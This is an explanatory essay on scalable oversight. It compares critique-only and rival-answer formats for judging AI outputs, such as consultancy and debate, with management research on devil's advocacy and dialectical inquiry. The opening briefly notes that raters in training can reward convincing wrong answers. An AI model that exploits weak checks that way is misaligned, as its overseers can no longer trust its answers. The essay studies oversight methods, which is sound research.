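# Critique Alone or a Competing Proposal in the Oversight of AI Systems

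## The two structures and how they are compared

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot reliably check. This is difficult partly because of how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) divides the problem into finding a training method under which honesty is the model's best policy and finding a mechanism that catches false statements from a model already in use.

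In both structures, a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, gives a verdict. Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024), for instance, used language models as stand-ins for human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The proposer is the system whose answer the judge must rule on. A second system can help the judge by acting as a critic, which assesses the proposer's answer without having to supply another, or by proposing and arguing for a rival answer, which is a second complete answer to the same task.

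Management researchers have studied much the same choice since 1969, in work on how executives should test a strategic plan before adopting it. They use "devil's advocacy" for criticism alone and "dialectical inquiry" when the opposition has to present a full plan of its own.

### Plans, critiques and counterplans

Suppose a firm's planners recommend a second factory because they expect demand to grow. Under the expert approach, the usual baseline in this research, the executive receives that recommendation and hears no opposition. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) treats this as the traditional way of making strategy, in which executives base decisions on the analysis and proposals of staff experts.

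Devil's advocacy adds a critic. *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin and Shapiro, 1982) lists four steps: planners develop a plan, they present it at a management briefing, management criticises it, and a final plan follows. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001) describes a group version in which one subgroup makes the proposal and another probes every element of it. A critic of the factory might point out that the demand forecast rests on two unusually good years, but would not have to say what the firm should do instead.

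In dialectical inquiry, someone takes the same data, replaces the plan's assumptions with opposed ones and works out the counterplan that follows. For example, a counterplan that assumes flat demand might have the firm rent capacity when it needs it instead of building it. The two sides debate, and the decision-makers then form a new plan. Jarupathirun and Zahedi (2004), in *Dialectic Decision Support Systems*, match these stages to the thesis, antithesis and synthesis of Hegel's philosophy. They stress that a synthesis is a broader view that absorbs the conflict, not a compromise. The firm's executive might conclude that the decision depends on the demand forecast, and pay for a market test before building or renting anything.

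A variant that Chanin and Shapiro ran with student teams in a business game shows how much work is involved. Three vice-presidents each prepared a conflicting plan from the same data. They had up to twelve minutes to present the plans, up to twelve more to debate them, six to agree on joint assumptions and decisions, and up to 45 to develop the final plan. The final plan usually differed from all the individual ones.

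The comparison goes back to Mason (1969). *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* set two criteria for a good planning technique. It should expose the assumptions under a plan so that management can reconsider them, and it should suggest new and more relevant ones. Mason thought existing techniques often failed to meet these criteria, and offered a field study at RMK Abrasives as evidence that the dialectical method could reveal assumptions.

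A critique can meet the first criterion. The second seems to favour a counterplan, since it is hard to judge a different assumption until someone has built on it. Cosier (1981) saw dialectical inquiry's requirement for an alternative course of action as the fundamental difference between the methods, but thought the benefits of examining assumptions might be available without one. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years after Mason. He separates passive participation, where the decision-maker receives prepared arguments, from active participation, where people produce the arguments themselves.

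### Six formats for judging an AI system's answer

The AI experiments also vary the amount and kind of opposition, but in smaller steps. A small program can serve as the example for all of them. The task is to return the largest number in a list. The proposer's program starts with a "best so far" of 0 and replaces it whenever it reads a larger number in the list. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

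| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The task and one program | Is this program correct? |
| Consultancy | The program and its proposer's case for it | Is this program correct? |
| Answer plus one critique | The program and one statement from a critic | Is this program correct? |
| Proposer-critic debate | The program, the critic's statement and an exchange between critic and proposer | Is this program correct? |
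| Two-answer debate | Two programs that the experimenter supplied, with an argument for each | Which program is correct? |
| Dual-proposer debate | Two programs that the debaters wrote themselves, with their exchange | Is each program correct? |

The names vary across the literature. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) calls the answer-only format "opening-only consultancy" and the single critique "opening-only debate". Many experiments also include direct question-answering, in which the judge attempts the task without help. This shows how hard the task is for the judge, but gives the judge no answer to rule on.

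A judge who sees only the answer has to find the bug unaided. In consultancy, the proposer also explains the answer, but no one argues against it. The proposer might trace the program step by step on the input 3, 8, 5, and every line of the explanation would be true. The judge would understand the program better but be no closer to finding the bug with negative numbers.

Consultancy has two versions. Kenton and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for whatever answer it produced. They reasoned that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline, which makes almost any form of debate look good.

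A single critique gives the judge a specific flaw to check. When the critic suggests trying −5 and −2, the judge can run the program on that list by hand in a minute, instead of searching through all possible lists for one that breaks it. Much of the hope for AI oversight by criticism rests on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

Proposer-critic debate lets the proposer respond to the critic. The proposer might reply that the list will hold exam scores, which are never negative, and the critic might quote the task, which mentions only numbers. In Elasky and colleagues' version, both sides write at the same time in each round, so neither sees the other's speech for that round. Their critic may agree with the proposer. In an earlier version by Kenton and colleagues, one debater chose its position and the other had to argue against it.

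In two-answer debate, the experimenter supplies both programs and gives each debater one to defend. Suppose the rival program correctly starts from the first number in the list instead of from 0. The judge knows that exactly one program is right, so they can reason by elimination. Once the first program fails on the list −5, −2, the judge can conclude that the second is correct without looking at it. A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time. Many of these experiments also use a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Debaters can then help by quoting the relevant passage, which is different from helping a judge check work that is already in full view.

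Dual-proposer debate removes the guarantee that one of the two answers is correct. Suppose the rival system writes its own program, which starts its "best so far" at −1,000. On the list −5, −2 it correctly returns −2, and the rival can show the judge that the proposer's program fails there. But on the list −5,000, −2,000 the rival's program returns −1,000, so this is a both-wrong case, in which neither program is correct. The rival's program is clearly better, since it fails on far fewer of the lists anyone is likely to try, but it is still incorrect. A judge who decides by elimination, as in two-answer debate, will accept a faulty program because of a valid objection to the other one. Elasky and Nakasako, who tested this format in early 2026, therefore let their judges rule that both answers were right or that both were wrong.

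Of the six formats, dual-proposer debate is the most similar to dialectical inquiry, because the opposition has to come up with an alternative rather than being given one, as it is in two-answer debate.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge who accepts the program that starts from 0 has made a false positive, which means accepting a wrong answer. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, is a false alarm (Elasky and colleagues call it a false negative). For example, a critic might wrongly claim that the correct program fails when the largest number appears twice, and the judge might believe it. When verdicts feed into training, a false positive does more harm than a false alarm. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds a reward from good work.

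Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hides this difference when most of the answers are correct. Suppose 75 of 100 programs are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 60 of the correct programs and rejects 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything | Tells some apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, of 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Wrong programs rejected, of 25 | 0 | 15 |
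| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| F1 for correct programs | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1 for wrong programs | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Accuracy cannot separate the two, though the first judge is useless as a check. Macro-F1 can. It starts from two quantities, which one works out separately for the correct programs and for the wrong ones. For the wrong programs, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were deserved, and recall is the share of the wrong programs that the judge rejected. The F1 score combines them:

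F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second judge rejected 30 programs, 15 of them rightly, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 15 out of 25, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.55. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for correct programs and the F1 for wrong ones, so a judge who never catches a wrong program can score at most 0.5. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) applies the same arithmetic to a real set of logic puzzles, where always agreeing with the proposer would give an accuracy of 60.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.378.

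A commenter on that post pointed out that macro-F1 changes with how often the judge accepts answers, even when the judge is guessing. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who accepts at random nine times in ten scores about 0.40. Since consultancy tends to make judges accept more often, this effect could account for part of debate's apparent gain.

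Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing, avoids this problem. It adds the share of correct answers accepted to the share of wrong answers rejected and subtracts one, which gives zero for any judge who guesses. In the table, the judge who accepts everything gets 0 and the other gets 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Balanced accuracy, the average of the same two shares, serves the same purpose on a different scale. Elasky and colleagues rechecked their comparisons with both measures, and their main result still held.

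Two-answer debate mostly avoids these complications. When one answer is always right and experimenters average over the order of the two, a judge who always picks the first speaker scores 50%, so plain accuracy is an adequate measure. However, 70% accuracy in a two-answer experiment is not equivalent to 70% in a single-answer experiment.

### Where the match with management is loose

We can test whether a program returns the largest number, but we can't check a business strategy against a known answer, because a firm that builds a factory never learns what renting would have brought. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, 1978) describes dialectical inquiry as a technique its advocates intended for such ill-structured problems, and notes that field studies had not shown it to improve objective performance. To measure performance, Cosier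 and his associates used tasks with a known answer, such as predicting a company's price-earnings ratio from a few financial indicators.

Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, objected that this applied a method for ill-structured problems to a well-structured one and also left out the structured debate. The objection has some merit. It also means that defenders of dialectical inquiry think it had the least chance to help in the management experiments most like the AI ones, where there is a right answer to score against.

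Managers can also merge the two plans, keeping the factory's location and the counterplan's caution, and both procedures end with a revised plan. A judge of AI work often has to accept or reject the work as it is. Even when merging is possible, it may not help, because starting the count somewhere between 0 and −1,000 only produces a third faulty program.

The critic's duties also differ, because a devil's advocate has to attack the plan whatever its merits, while the critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues may agree. Its silence or assent therefore carries information that a devil's advocate's objections do not. A critic told always to oppose is closer to the devil's advocate used in boardrooms, and will sometimes have to invent a fault in a sound program.

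The procedures also differ in the kind of error they are meant to catch. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a management science paper that builds on Mason's work, recommends the dialectical method against errors "of the third kind", which means solving the wrong problem. If the user needed the most frequent number in the list, a judge who approves a flawless program for finding the largest has neither approved a faulty program nor rejected a sound one. Most AI formats take the task as fixed and have no way to record this mistake, though it does occur. Elasky and Nakasako found that when models argued over each other's code, they often exposed ambiguous task descriptions and broken tests that consultancy had missed.

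## Experiments in which decision-makers read a critique or a counterplan

Between 1978 and 1984, Cosier, Schwenk and their colleagues ran a series of experiments in which each subject read a recommendation and someone else's written opposition to it, then decided alone. The subjects could not argue with whoever had written the opposition. This setup is fairly close to that of a judge reviewing an AI system's work, who also receives the critique or rival answer already written, but it is a poor model of a board meeting. The subjects were all human, and most were business students.

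### The dispute over the counterplan

The best argument for having a counterplan comes from Mason's field study. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost completely opposed views of how the business worked. They had to decide before they could test either view. Mason took routine figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that each one could support either camp's plan. Since the same data fit both plans, the executives could not be disagreeing about the data, as they had thought, and had to look at their assumptions instead.

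Without a second plan, a critic would struggle to show that the same figures can support a different decision. If a critic of the new factory calls the demand forecast shaky, the planners can reply that the figures support them. They can't give that reply to someone who uses the same figures to argue for renting. Mitroff, Mason's main collaborator, wrote with Emshoff in 1979 that there was no better way to show each side that its own assumptions were open to question than to debate the key ones. They did not expect either side to persuade the other.

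In the title of his 1981 reply, Cosier asked whether dialectical inquiry was "a case of premature acceptance". He thought a critique might reveal assumptions without anyone having to specify an alternative. If so, the extra work of writing a counterplan may be wasted. A counterplan also has its own assumptions, which may be just as bad as the plan's. Cosier wanted better evidence too, since Mason and Mitroff's field studies had not compared dialectical inquiry with anything else. He asked where medicine would be if doctors dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings.

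Mason and Mitroff replied that the experiments did not test a true dialectic, which in their view needs two or more groups who actively take part in working out what the problem is. Mitroff added in 1982 that dialectical inquiry was a learning process in which people with a stake in the outcome ("not naive subjects") discover options that nobody had listed, rather than a way of picking the best option from a given list. He accepted that dialectical inquiry might be best for finding new alternatives, and experimentation for choosing among them once the list was reasonably complete.

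This is a reasonable defence of dialectical inquiry as a tool for executives, but a much weaker one for AI oversight. Someone who checks an AI system's answer is usually a naive subject in Mitroff's sense, because they had no part in producing either answer and only have to give a verdict. So most of the features that Mason and Mitroff disliked in the experiments make the experiments relevant to AI oversight.

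### Forecasting from three cues

Many of the experiments used a forecasting task. Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, had 96 business undergraduates predict a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. The students had three cues to go on:

- the current ratio, which compares a firm's short-term assets with its short-term debts
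- inventory turnover, which measures how quickly the firm sells its stock
- the ratio of debt to equity

One group of students read only an expert's plan for making forecasts. A second group read the plan and a critique of it, and a third read the plan and a counterplan. Each student then made forecasts, which the experimenters could score for accuracy.

Psychologists call this kind of task multiple-cue probability learning, because people have to work out from a series of cases how much weight each cue deserves. In the simplest version, the experimenter generates the cases from a formula:

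price-earnings ratio = a + b₁ × current ratio + b₂ × inventory turnover + b₃ × debt-to-equity + noise

The subject does not know the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃. The experimenter can also choose how uncertain to make the task by adding noise. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the ratio that the cues account for. If R² is 0.6, even a subject who knew the exact weights would leave 40% of the variation unexplained. This is useful for the experimenter because the subject cannot tell from the first case whether a forecast missed because of bad advice or bad luck.

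*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, 1978) reports two experiments, one of which tested the effect of conflict on its own. In that experiment, 84 MBA students received opposed predictions in some trials and broadly similar ones in others. Simko quotes the result that the students found the conflicting advice more helpful but made no more accurate forecasts with it. This is a problem for the early case for dialectical inquiry, which rested largely on managers' favourable reactions in field studies, because people can sincerely feel that a disagreement has helped them when it has not.

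The comparisons between critique and counterplan did not favour the counterplan either. Chanin and Shapiro, who criticised this research, surveyed several of the laboratory studies, including ones that Cosier published in 1978 and 1980. They summarised the results as showing that dialectical inquiry was worse than devil's advocacy and the expert approach, or at best as effective. The comparison with the expert approach is more surprising, because it means that adding a second report did not improve on a single unopposed one.

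Schwenk and Cosier suggested, as an explanation, that a reader with two contradictory plans is under some pressure to choose between them, while a reader with only one plan and a critique of it might be more inclined to form assumptions from the data than to accept anyone else's.

Suppose the price-earnings ratio depends mostly on inventory turnover, but the expert's report attributes it to the current ratio and the counter-report attributes it to debt. A subject who relies on either report, or averages the two, will forecast badly because neither report uses the cue that matters most. A subject who has read a good critique of the expert's theory knows only that the theory is doubtful, which is less information but leaves the subject free to consider inventory turnover.

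The same reasoning implies that a counterplan should do well when it is right, because its reader already has the correct rule, while the reader of a critique still has to find it. So the value of a counterplan should vary more with circumstances than the value of a critique.

One of Cosier's 1980 experiments loosely fits this expectation. He compared the two methods in three decision contexts and at three levels of goal difficulty. Across all contexts, he found no significant difference between the methods, but context seemed to matter when subjects used dialectical inquiry. A context effect could have other causes, though, and the order in which subjects met the contexts also made a difference. Goal difficulty significantly affected decision quality only once Cosier divided the subjects by how relevant and meaningful they found the goals.

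### Adding the critique back in

In 1982 Schwenk repeated the conditions of the price-earnings experiment and added one in which students received the expert's plan, a critique of it and a counterplan. According to Simko, both this combination and the critique alone produced better results than the counterplan alone or the unopposed report.

This is probably the most informative result in the series because it separates the effect of reading a counterplan from the effect of not reading a critique, which the earlier comparisons had combined. If counterplans did harm by distracting readers or tempting them to choose between two bad options, adding one to a critique should have cancelled the critique's benefit. Any harm was apparently too small to do that. The counterplan condition may therefore have been weak because readers were not told what was wrong with the first plan.

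Chanin and Shapiro thought that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel". They argued that dialectical inquiry had always included criticism of the plan, and that Cosier and Schwenk had left it out by giving people two written proposals and calling that a dialectic. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't show that the counterplan helps. If a critique plus a counterplan works about as well as a critique alone, the critique may account for the whole benefit, and a supporter of dialectical inquiry would need to show that the combination does better. The lesson for AI oversight is that two answers side by side are a weak check unless someone also argues about their faults.

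### Running a shop

The second experiment in the 1978 paper used a less artificial task. According to Simko, 108 business undergraduates each ran a small retail operation that sold two products. They made eight rounds of decisions on price, product mix, advertising and sales promotion. The researchers had placed the students in three markets that each worked differently, without telling them. After the second round, some students received a plan from an expert, some a plan and a critique, and some a plan and a counterplan. A control group received nothing.

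Performance was measured by profit in dollars. Students who read the critique outperformed both those who read the counterplan and those who read only the plan in all three markets. They outperformed the control group in two of the three. Cosier concluded that the conflict in dialectical inquiry seemed valuable but that there might be better ways to present it.

The control group, which received no advice, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in one market students with a plan and a critique did no better. A critique may partly just undo the influence of the plan it criticises, in which case its benefit depends on how misleading the plan was. The comparison with an unopposed plan shows how much a critique protects someone who will read the plan anyway, but not whether reading the plan was a good idea. This comparison is the more relevant one for oversight because a judge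 of AI work can't usually avoid reading the answer, but an answer-only condition would not detect harm caused by reading the answer.

### Plans with no right answer

Two more experiments used business cases, in which subjects wrote recommendations instead of trying to match a target number. *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning* (Cosier and Aplin, 1980) studied 32 planners from the United Way of America, a charity, which partly answers the complaint about naive subjects. Each planner received a case and a committee report by mail and sent back a plan for judges to evaluate. The report's form depended on the condition.

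The dialectical condition generally produced the worst plans of the four. The judges thought that these plans were too cautious, and that the planners who had read a critique chose a significantly more appropriate degree of risk. Perhaps a person alone with two opposed plans looks for a safe position between them. Simko was not surprised that planners working alone, without debate, did badly. The sample is very small, with about eight planners per condition if Cosier and Aplin divided them evenly. "Quality" here means the judges' opinion.

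*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) comes closest to testing Mitroff's claim that dialectical inquiry is for discovering alternatives. Subjects read about a company, then produced alternative strategies and final recommendations. Schwenk presented the expert report, the devil's advocacy and the dialectical inquiry either in writing or on videotape, and gave a control group no planning help.

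Subjects who read the critique generated more strategic alternatives than those who read the dialectical or expert materials, although on Mitroff's account the counterplan should have produced the most new strategies. Readers of the critique also generated fewer alternatives for the company's functional areas (such as marketing or production) than the control group, as did subjects who watched the dialectical inquiry or the expert on videotape. It is hard to find a single explanation for why the critique had this effect only in writing and the other two treatments only on videotape. With seven groups and several outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

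A more useful finding is that devil's advocacy reduced the expert report's effect on subjects' final recommendations, while dialectical inquiry did not. This agrees with the suggestion that a critique works by making readers less attached to the plan. A counterplan may leave the first plan as one of two respectable options, so a reader who was already inclined to accept the first plan can still do so.

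Reducing the expert's influence is only an improvement if the expert was wrong, though. A case study has no known answer, so Schwenk's result doesn't show whether the critique made people better at recognising a bad recommendation or just more reluctant to follow any recommendation, including good ones. Subjects' own reports don't settle this either, since subjects were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with the expert approach, even though only one of the two had reduced the expert's influence.

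### Objections to the experiments

Much of the case against the counterplan comes from the cue-prediction task. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) argued that this task may have biased the comparison. Their own experiment suggested that the order of presentation affected the results. They concluded that how earlier researchers had implemented both methods was seriously in question.

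The order in which people read the plan and the counterplan could distort the comparison. If people favour whatever they read last, a researcher who always puts the counterplan second will get good results for dialectical inquiry when the counterplan is accurate and bad results when it is not. Neither result would be much evidence of the value of having two plans. Researchers usually correct for this by reversing the order for half the subjects, much as AI researchers do in two-answer debate.

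This objection weakens the forecasting results more than the others. The shop experiment and the two case studies used different tasks, and the critique mostly did better in those too. But each has its own problem, either a small sample, subjective scoring or effects that varied across media. Cosier defended controlled research in 1983 but acknowledged that it rests on the assumptions that researchers can create a dialectic in a controlled setting and that they can measure its effectiveness by whether decisions improve. His critics mainly denied the first assumption. Chanin pointed out that Cosier had studied individuals while Mitroff had worked with groups, which made their results hard to compare in any case.

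Fjermestad found the same split when he reviewed fifty years of this research. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. The two kinds of study differ in several ways at once. The experiments mostly used students, while the field studies used working managers with leaders in the room. He also found that results depended on whether people took part actively or passively. So even if people who only read the opposing case prefer critiques, people who have to produce it may not.

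## Experiments in which groups wrote the critique or counterplan themselves

In the experiments on forecasting, shops and business cases, subjects received a ready-made critique or counterplan. Other researchers asked people to write their own, usually in groups that then had to agree on one decision. Dialectical inquiry did much better when people did this, and sometimes beat devil's advocacy. The participants were again human, some of them working managers.

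### Running a firm for three simulated years

Chanin and Shapiro used the Executive Game, in which up to nine firms make and sell the same product and compete for the highest return on investment. Their 200 final-year undergraduates formed 51 firms, each with a president and three vice-presidents. The game lasted 12 simulated quarters. Each week the firms made decisions for one quarter and saw the results almost immediately. Dialectical firms debated three rival plans, one from each vice-president, while devil's advocacy firms criticised a single plan. Control firms could decide however they liked.

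Firms that used devil's advocacy made $808,000 in profit, almost double the control firms' $438,000. The dialectical firms sold slightly more units than the devil's advocacy firms (635,000 compared with 599,000) at a slightly lower cost per unit ($27.64 compared with $28.80). But Chanin and Shapiro found no stable, significant difference between the two conflict methods across their measures, and the difference in sales is significant only on a one-tailed test, which does not test whether devil's advocacy is better.

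The design also makes the comparison hard to trust. Chanin and Shapiro gave each method to two whole class sections, so a method could have seemed better only because its classes were livelier. They also describe one industry as dialectical and another as control, which suggests that firms competed mainly against others using the same method. If so, a price war in one industry would have lowered the profits of every firm in it and made their method look less effective.

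Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984) fixed both problems in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*. They randomly assigned 24 teams to four methods, six teams to each, and divided the teams into three industries of eight, with two teams from each method in every industry. Besides the two conflict methods, they tested the nominal group technique and Delphi. In the nominal group technique, members work out decisions alone, then pool them and vote. In Delphi, members never meet, but submit plans to a coordinator and get back a summary.

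| Measure | Dialectical inquiry | Devil's advocacy | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank in industry (1 is best) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.028 |
| Return on investment | 16.13% | 13.76% | 0.011 |
| Net profit | $363,000 | $240,000 | 0.078 |
| Market share | 13.8% | 12.7% | 0.074 |
| Sales | 21,332 | 18,662 | 0.023 |

All six dialectical teams finished in the top half of their industry, compared with three of the six devil's advocacy teams. Chanin and colleagues wrote that dialectical inquiry was significantly better on all five measures, but two of the p-values in their own table are above the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good.)

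The p-values are also mostly one-tailed. A two-tailed test seems fairer, since Cosier's experiments had already suggested the opposite result, and it would double the one-tailed values. The p-value for the difference in rank would then be 0.056, just short of significance. The paper has misprints too. The p-value for profit does not match the test statistic beside it, and the table gives the dialectical teams' ranks a standard deviation of 2.3, which is impossible for six teams that all finished between first and fourth. The dialectical teams' advantage in return on investment holds up when recalculated, so the study is some evidence for dialectical inquiry, though much weaker evidence than its text suggests.

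If the advantage is real, having three plans instead of one does not seem to fully explain it. Members of the nominal group and Delphi teams also worked out their own decisions before seeing anyone else's, but those teams had mean ranks of only 4.7 and 6.8, which suggests that the debate added something. The dialectical teams may also have held better-organised meetings. Chanin and Shapiro had classed dialectical inquiry as a high-structure method and devil's advocacy as a medium-structure one, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of rival plans from the effect of a stricter procedure.

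Another possible explanation is that people learn a lot by writing a plan. In the 1984 study, students in the dialectical teams scored 15.44 on tests about the game, against 13.07 for those in the devil's advocacy teams. Chanin and Shapiro had found no such difference two years earlier, so the evidence is mixed. If this explanation is right, the result is less likely to carry over to AI oversight, because the rival system writes the second answer and the judge doesn't get the practice of working it out.

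### Business cases scored by judges

Simko describes an experiment from *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986). Each group of MBA students discussed a written business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, which asks members to talk until they agree. Management academics then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

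Both conflict methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry was also more effective than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions, as Mason had claimed. One possible reason is that in Schweiger's version, one subgroup presented a plan with its assumptions, and the other had to negate those assumptions before it could build a counterplan. A devil's advocate can raise valid objections to a plan's costs or timing without addressing its assumptions.

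Unlike the expert approach, consensus starts without a recommendation. Outperforming consensus therefore shows that organised conflict improves a discussion among equals, but not that a critique or counterplan would protect someone from a persuasive but mistaken expert, which is closer to the problem a judge of AI work faces.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, asked whether the groups were doing more than copying their ablest member. A group can outperform its average member by adopting the best plan any member proposes, but to outperform its best member it has to produce something no member had come up with alone. Groups using dialectical inquiry outperformed their best member on both recommendations and assumptions, and groups using devil's advocacy did so on recommendations. Consensus groups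 did not significantly outperform even their average member.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, this time with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, and members said they had re-examined their own assumptions more. But the two methods did not differ from each other, so the earlier advantage in assumptions did not reappear. Because these were working managers who took an active part, the result counts against the view that dialectical inquiry had disappointed in the laboratory only because the subjects were naive students. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions and reached them faster.

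Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite of the 1986 result. In their 25 groups, devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but the groups using it took longer to produce a plan, perhaps because they were repairing the assumptions that the critic had attacked. Stone and colleagues also sorted people by cognitive complexity, which is roughly the ability to see a problem from several angles and combine them. Devil's advocacy worked badly in groups whose members were low in this ability. These groups made worse recommendations than the others, and a few people did more of the talking.

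That makes some sense, because a critique leaves the group to find a replacement for the plan it rejects. A counterplan supplies one, which may matter more to people who would struggle to think of their own.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared the two methods with the expert approach in groups that met face to face or communicated by computer. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than either dialectical or expert groups. This resembles Schwenk's earlier result that readers of a critique thought of more strategies than readers of a counterplan. So working in a group does not by itself produce the advantage that Chanin's dialectical teams had. The computer groups considered more alternatives than the face-to-face groups but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

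Conflict sometimes had social drawbacks. The consensus groups in the 1986 experiment were more satisfied than the others, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision. The middle managers also accepted decisions less readily after organised conflict. This matters more to an executive, whose good strategy can fail if the people who must carry it out resent it, than to a judge who only has to rule on an answer.

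How satisfied groups are with the conflict methods may depend on the task. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, reran the 1986 design in the Executive Game with 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. This time participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, and found the dialectical debate "exhilarating". Because the game has winners, arguing with teammates may have felt more like preparing for a contest than quarrelling. The dialectical groups also spent more on factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning, but it could also have been overinvestment. There were only two groups of managers per method, too few to conclude much about managers in particular.

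### Pooling the studies

With so many small and conflicting experiments, counting which method won each one would be misleading. A meta-analysis instead converts each result to a common scale and averages them, giving larger studies more weight. A common measure is the standardised difference:

d = (mean under method A − mean under method B) / standard deviation

Mean returns on investment in the 1984 game were 16.13 and 13.76, with a pooled standard deviation of about 1.52, so d is about 1.6. That would be a very large effect for a change in how teams run their meetings. But with only six teams on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.8, or from a small benefit to an implausibly large one, so the result would carry little weight in a meta-analysis.

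*A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) used meta-analysis to settle a dispute over a collection of these studies. It reached different conclusions from an earlier review and found neither method superior. Simko was convinced enough to drop devil's advocacy from his own experiments and work on improving dialectical inquiry.

Schwenk's second meta-analysis, in 1990, added a comparison with an unopposed expert. Devil's advocacy outperformed the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not outperform it on ill-structured tasks, the kind its advocates had designed it for. Again, neither conflict method outperformed the other.

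These findings can all be true if the effects are small, even though a method that beats the expert approach ought to beat one that doesn't. Suppose a critique improves decisions by 0.3 standard deviations over the expert approach and a counterplan improves them by 0.15. The counterplan then differs from each of the other two by 0.15, and a collection of studies large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 could easily miss one that size. Failing to find a difference between the critique and the counterplan is therefore weak evidence that they are equal. Real differences could also cancel out in the average, for example if counterplans helped the teams that wrote them and misled the individuals who only read them.

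Fjermestad found that field cases favoured dialectical inquiry and experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Both kinds of study can be right because they made different comparisons. Mason, Mitroff and their associates asked whether dialectical inquiry helped managers who had been stuck, while experimenters asked whether it helped more than a critique would have. A firm might gain a lot from a dialectical debate but could have gained as much from a good critic, with less work.

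In 1979, Mason and Mitroff described the case of "Majestic Metals", a disguised company. Managers there formed groups and made their assumptions explicit. They debated these assumptions within each group and then between groups, and combined the results into a decision. Mason and Mitroff concluded that this process had let management base its decision on the broadest possible knowledge. They may well have been right, but the case can't show whether a critic alone would have helped as much, because nobody could observe the same managers making the same decision that way.

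The choice of firms may also have made dialectical inquiry look more effective than it was. Mason and Mitroff said that their studies often began when managers were already disillusioned with ordinary planning techniques. Organisations that ask for help at a low point often improve whatever they try, so some of the improvement that managers credited to the method might have happened anyway.

On the other hand, the executives in Mason's original field study really believed in their rival plans, and most experiments lacked that conviction. When an experimenter tells half a group to negate the other half's assumptions, the people who write the counterplan may not think it is any good. If sincere opposition works better than assigned opposition, the experiments will have underestimated how much dialectical inquiry can help a company that is really divided.

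### Sincere and assigned dissent

The term "devil's advocate" comes from an office the Catholic Church created in 1587, whose holder was assigned to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Church abolished the office in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), along with two experiments in which she tested whether sincerity makes a difference.

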